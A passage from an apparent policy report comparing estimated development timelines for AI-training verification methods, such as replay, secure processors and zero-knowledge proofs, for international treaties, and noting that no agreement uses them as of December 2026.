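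The published timelines differ widely. Scher and Thiergart made their estimates in 2024, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues made theirs in 2026.

| Method | Estimated development time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth limits between pods | Under 1 year | Scher and Thiergart |
| Secure processors beside existing chips | Under 2 years to design and test | Scher and Thiergart |
| Chips limited to inference | 1–4 years | Scher and Thiergart |
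| Replay in a mutually trusted data centre | 1–5 years | Scher and Thiergart |
| Secure processors built into new AI chips | 3–5 years | Scher and Thiergart |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of sampled training steps | About 3 years, to mid-2029 | Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues |
| Custom verification chips | 6–10 years | Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues |

These figures make it doubtful that treaty proposals chose replay simply because it is ready now. Re-running a segment is easy for someone who has the code and the chips, but building a data centre that two rival states trust is much harder, which is why Scher and Thiergart's range for replay extends to five years. Their estimate for secure add-on processors was shorter, but it covered only design and testing, and making enough of them for millions of chips would take more time.

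The best order depends on when governments will want an agreement. AI 2040 forecasts that companies will build AI smarter than humans within one to ten years. If governments acted at the early end of that range, they would have to use inspections, bandwidth limits and whatever replay they could arrange. An agreement in 2029, the date in Plan A's scenario, might come late enough to use proofs or add-on processors, if governments and companies paid to develop them in the meantime.

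### No agreement uses them yet

As of early December 2026, no international agreement in force uses replay, zero-knowledge proofs or trusted execution to verify AI training. The field that would supply the tools is still small. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* (Cankaya) describes an early workshop on treaty verification where about 40 people planned what to build. In August 2026, *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that a small group of engineers was still developing the technology.

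The US–China paper by Shih and colleagues, published on 24 November, calls for more research and testing, and for talks with public authorities and industry, to find arrangements both countries could accept.
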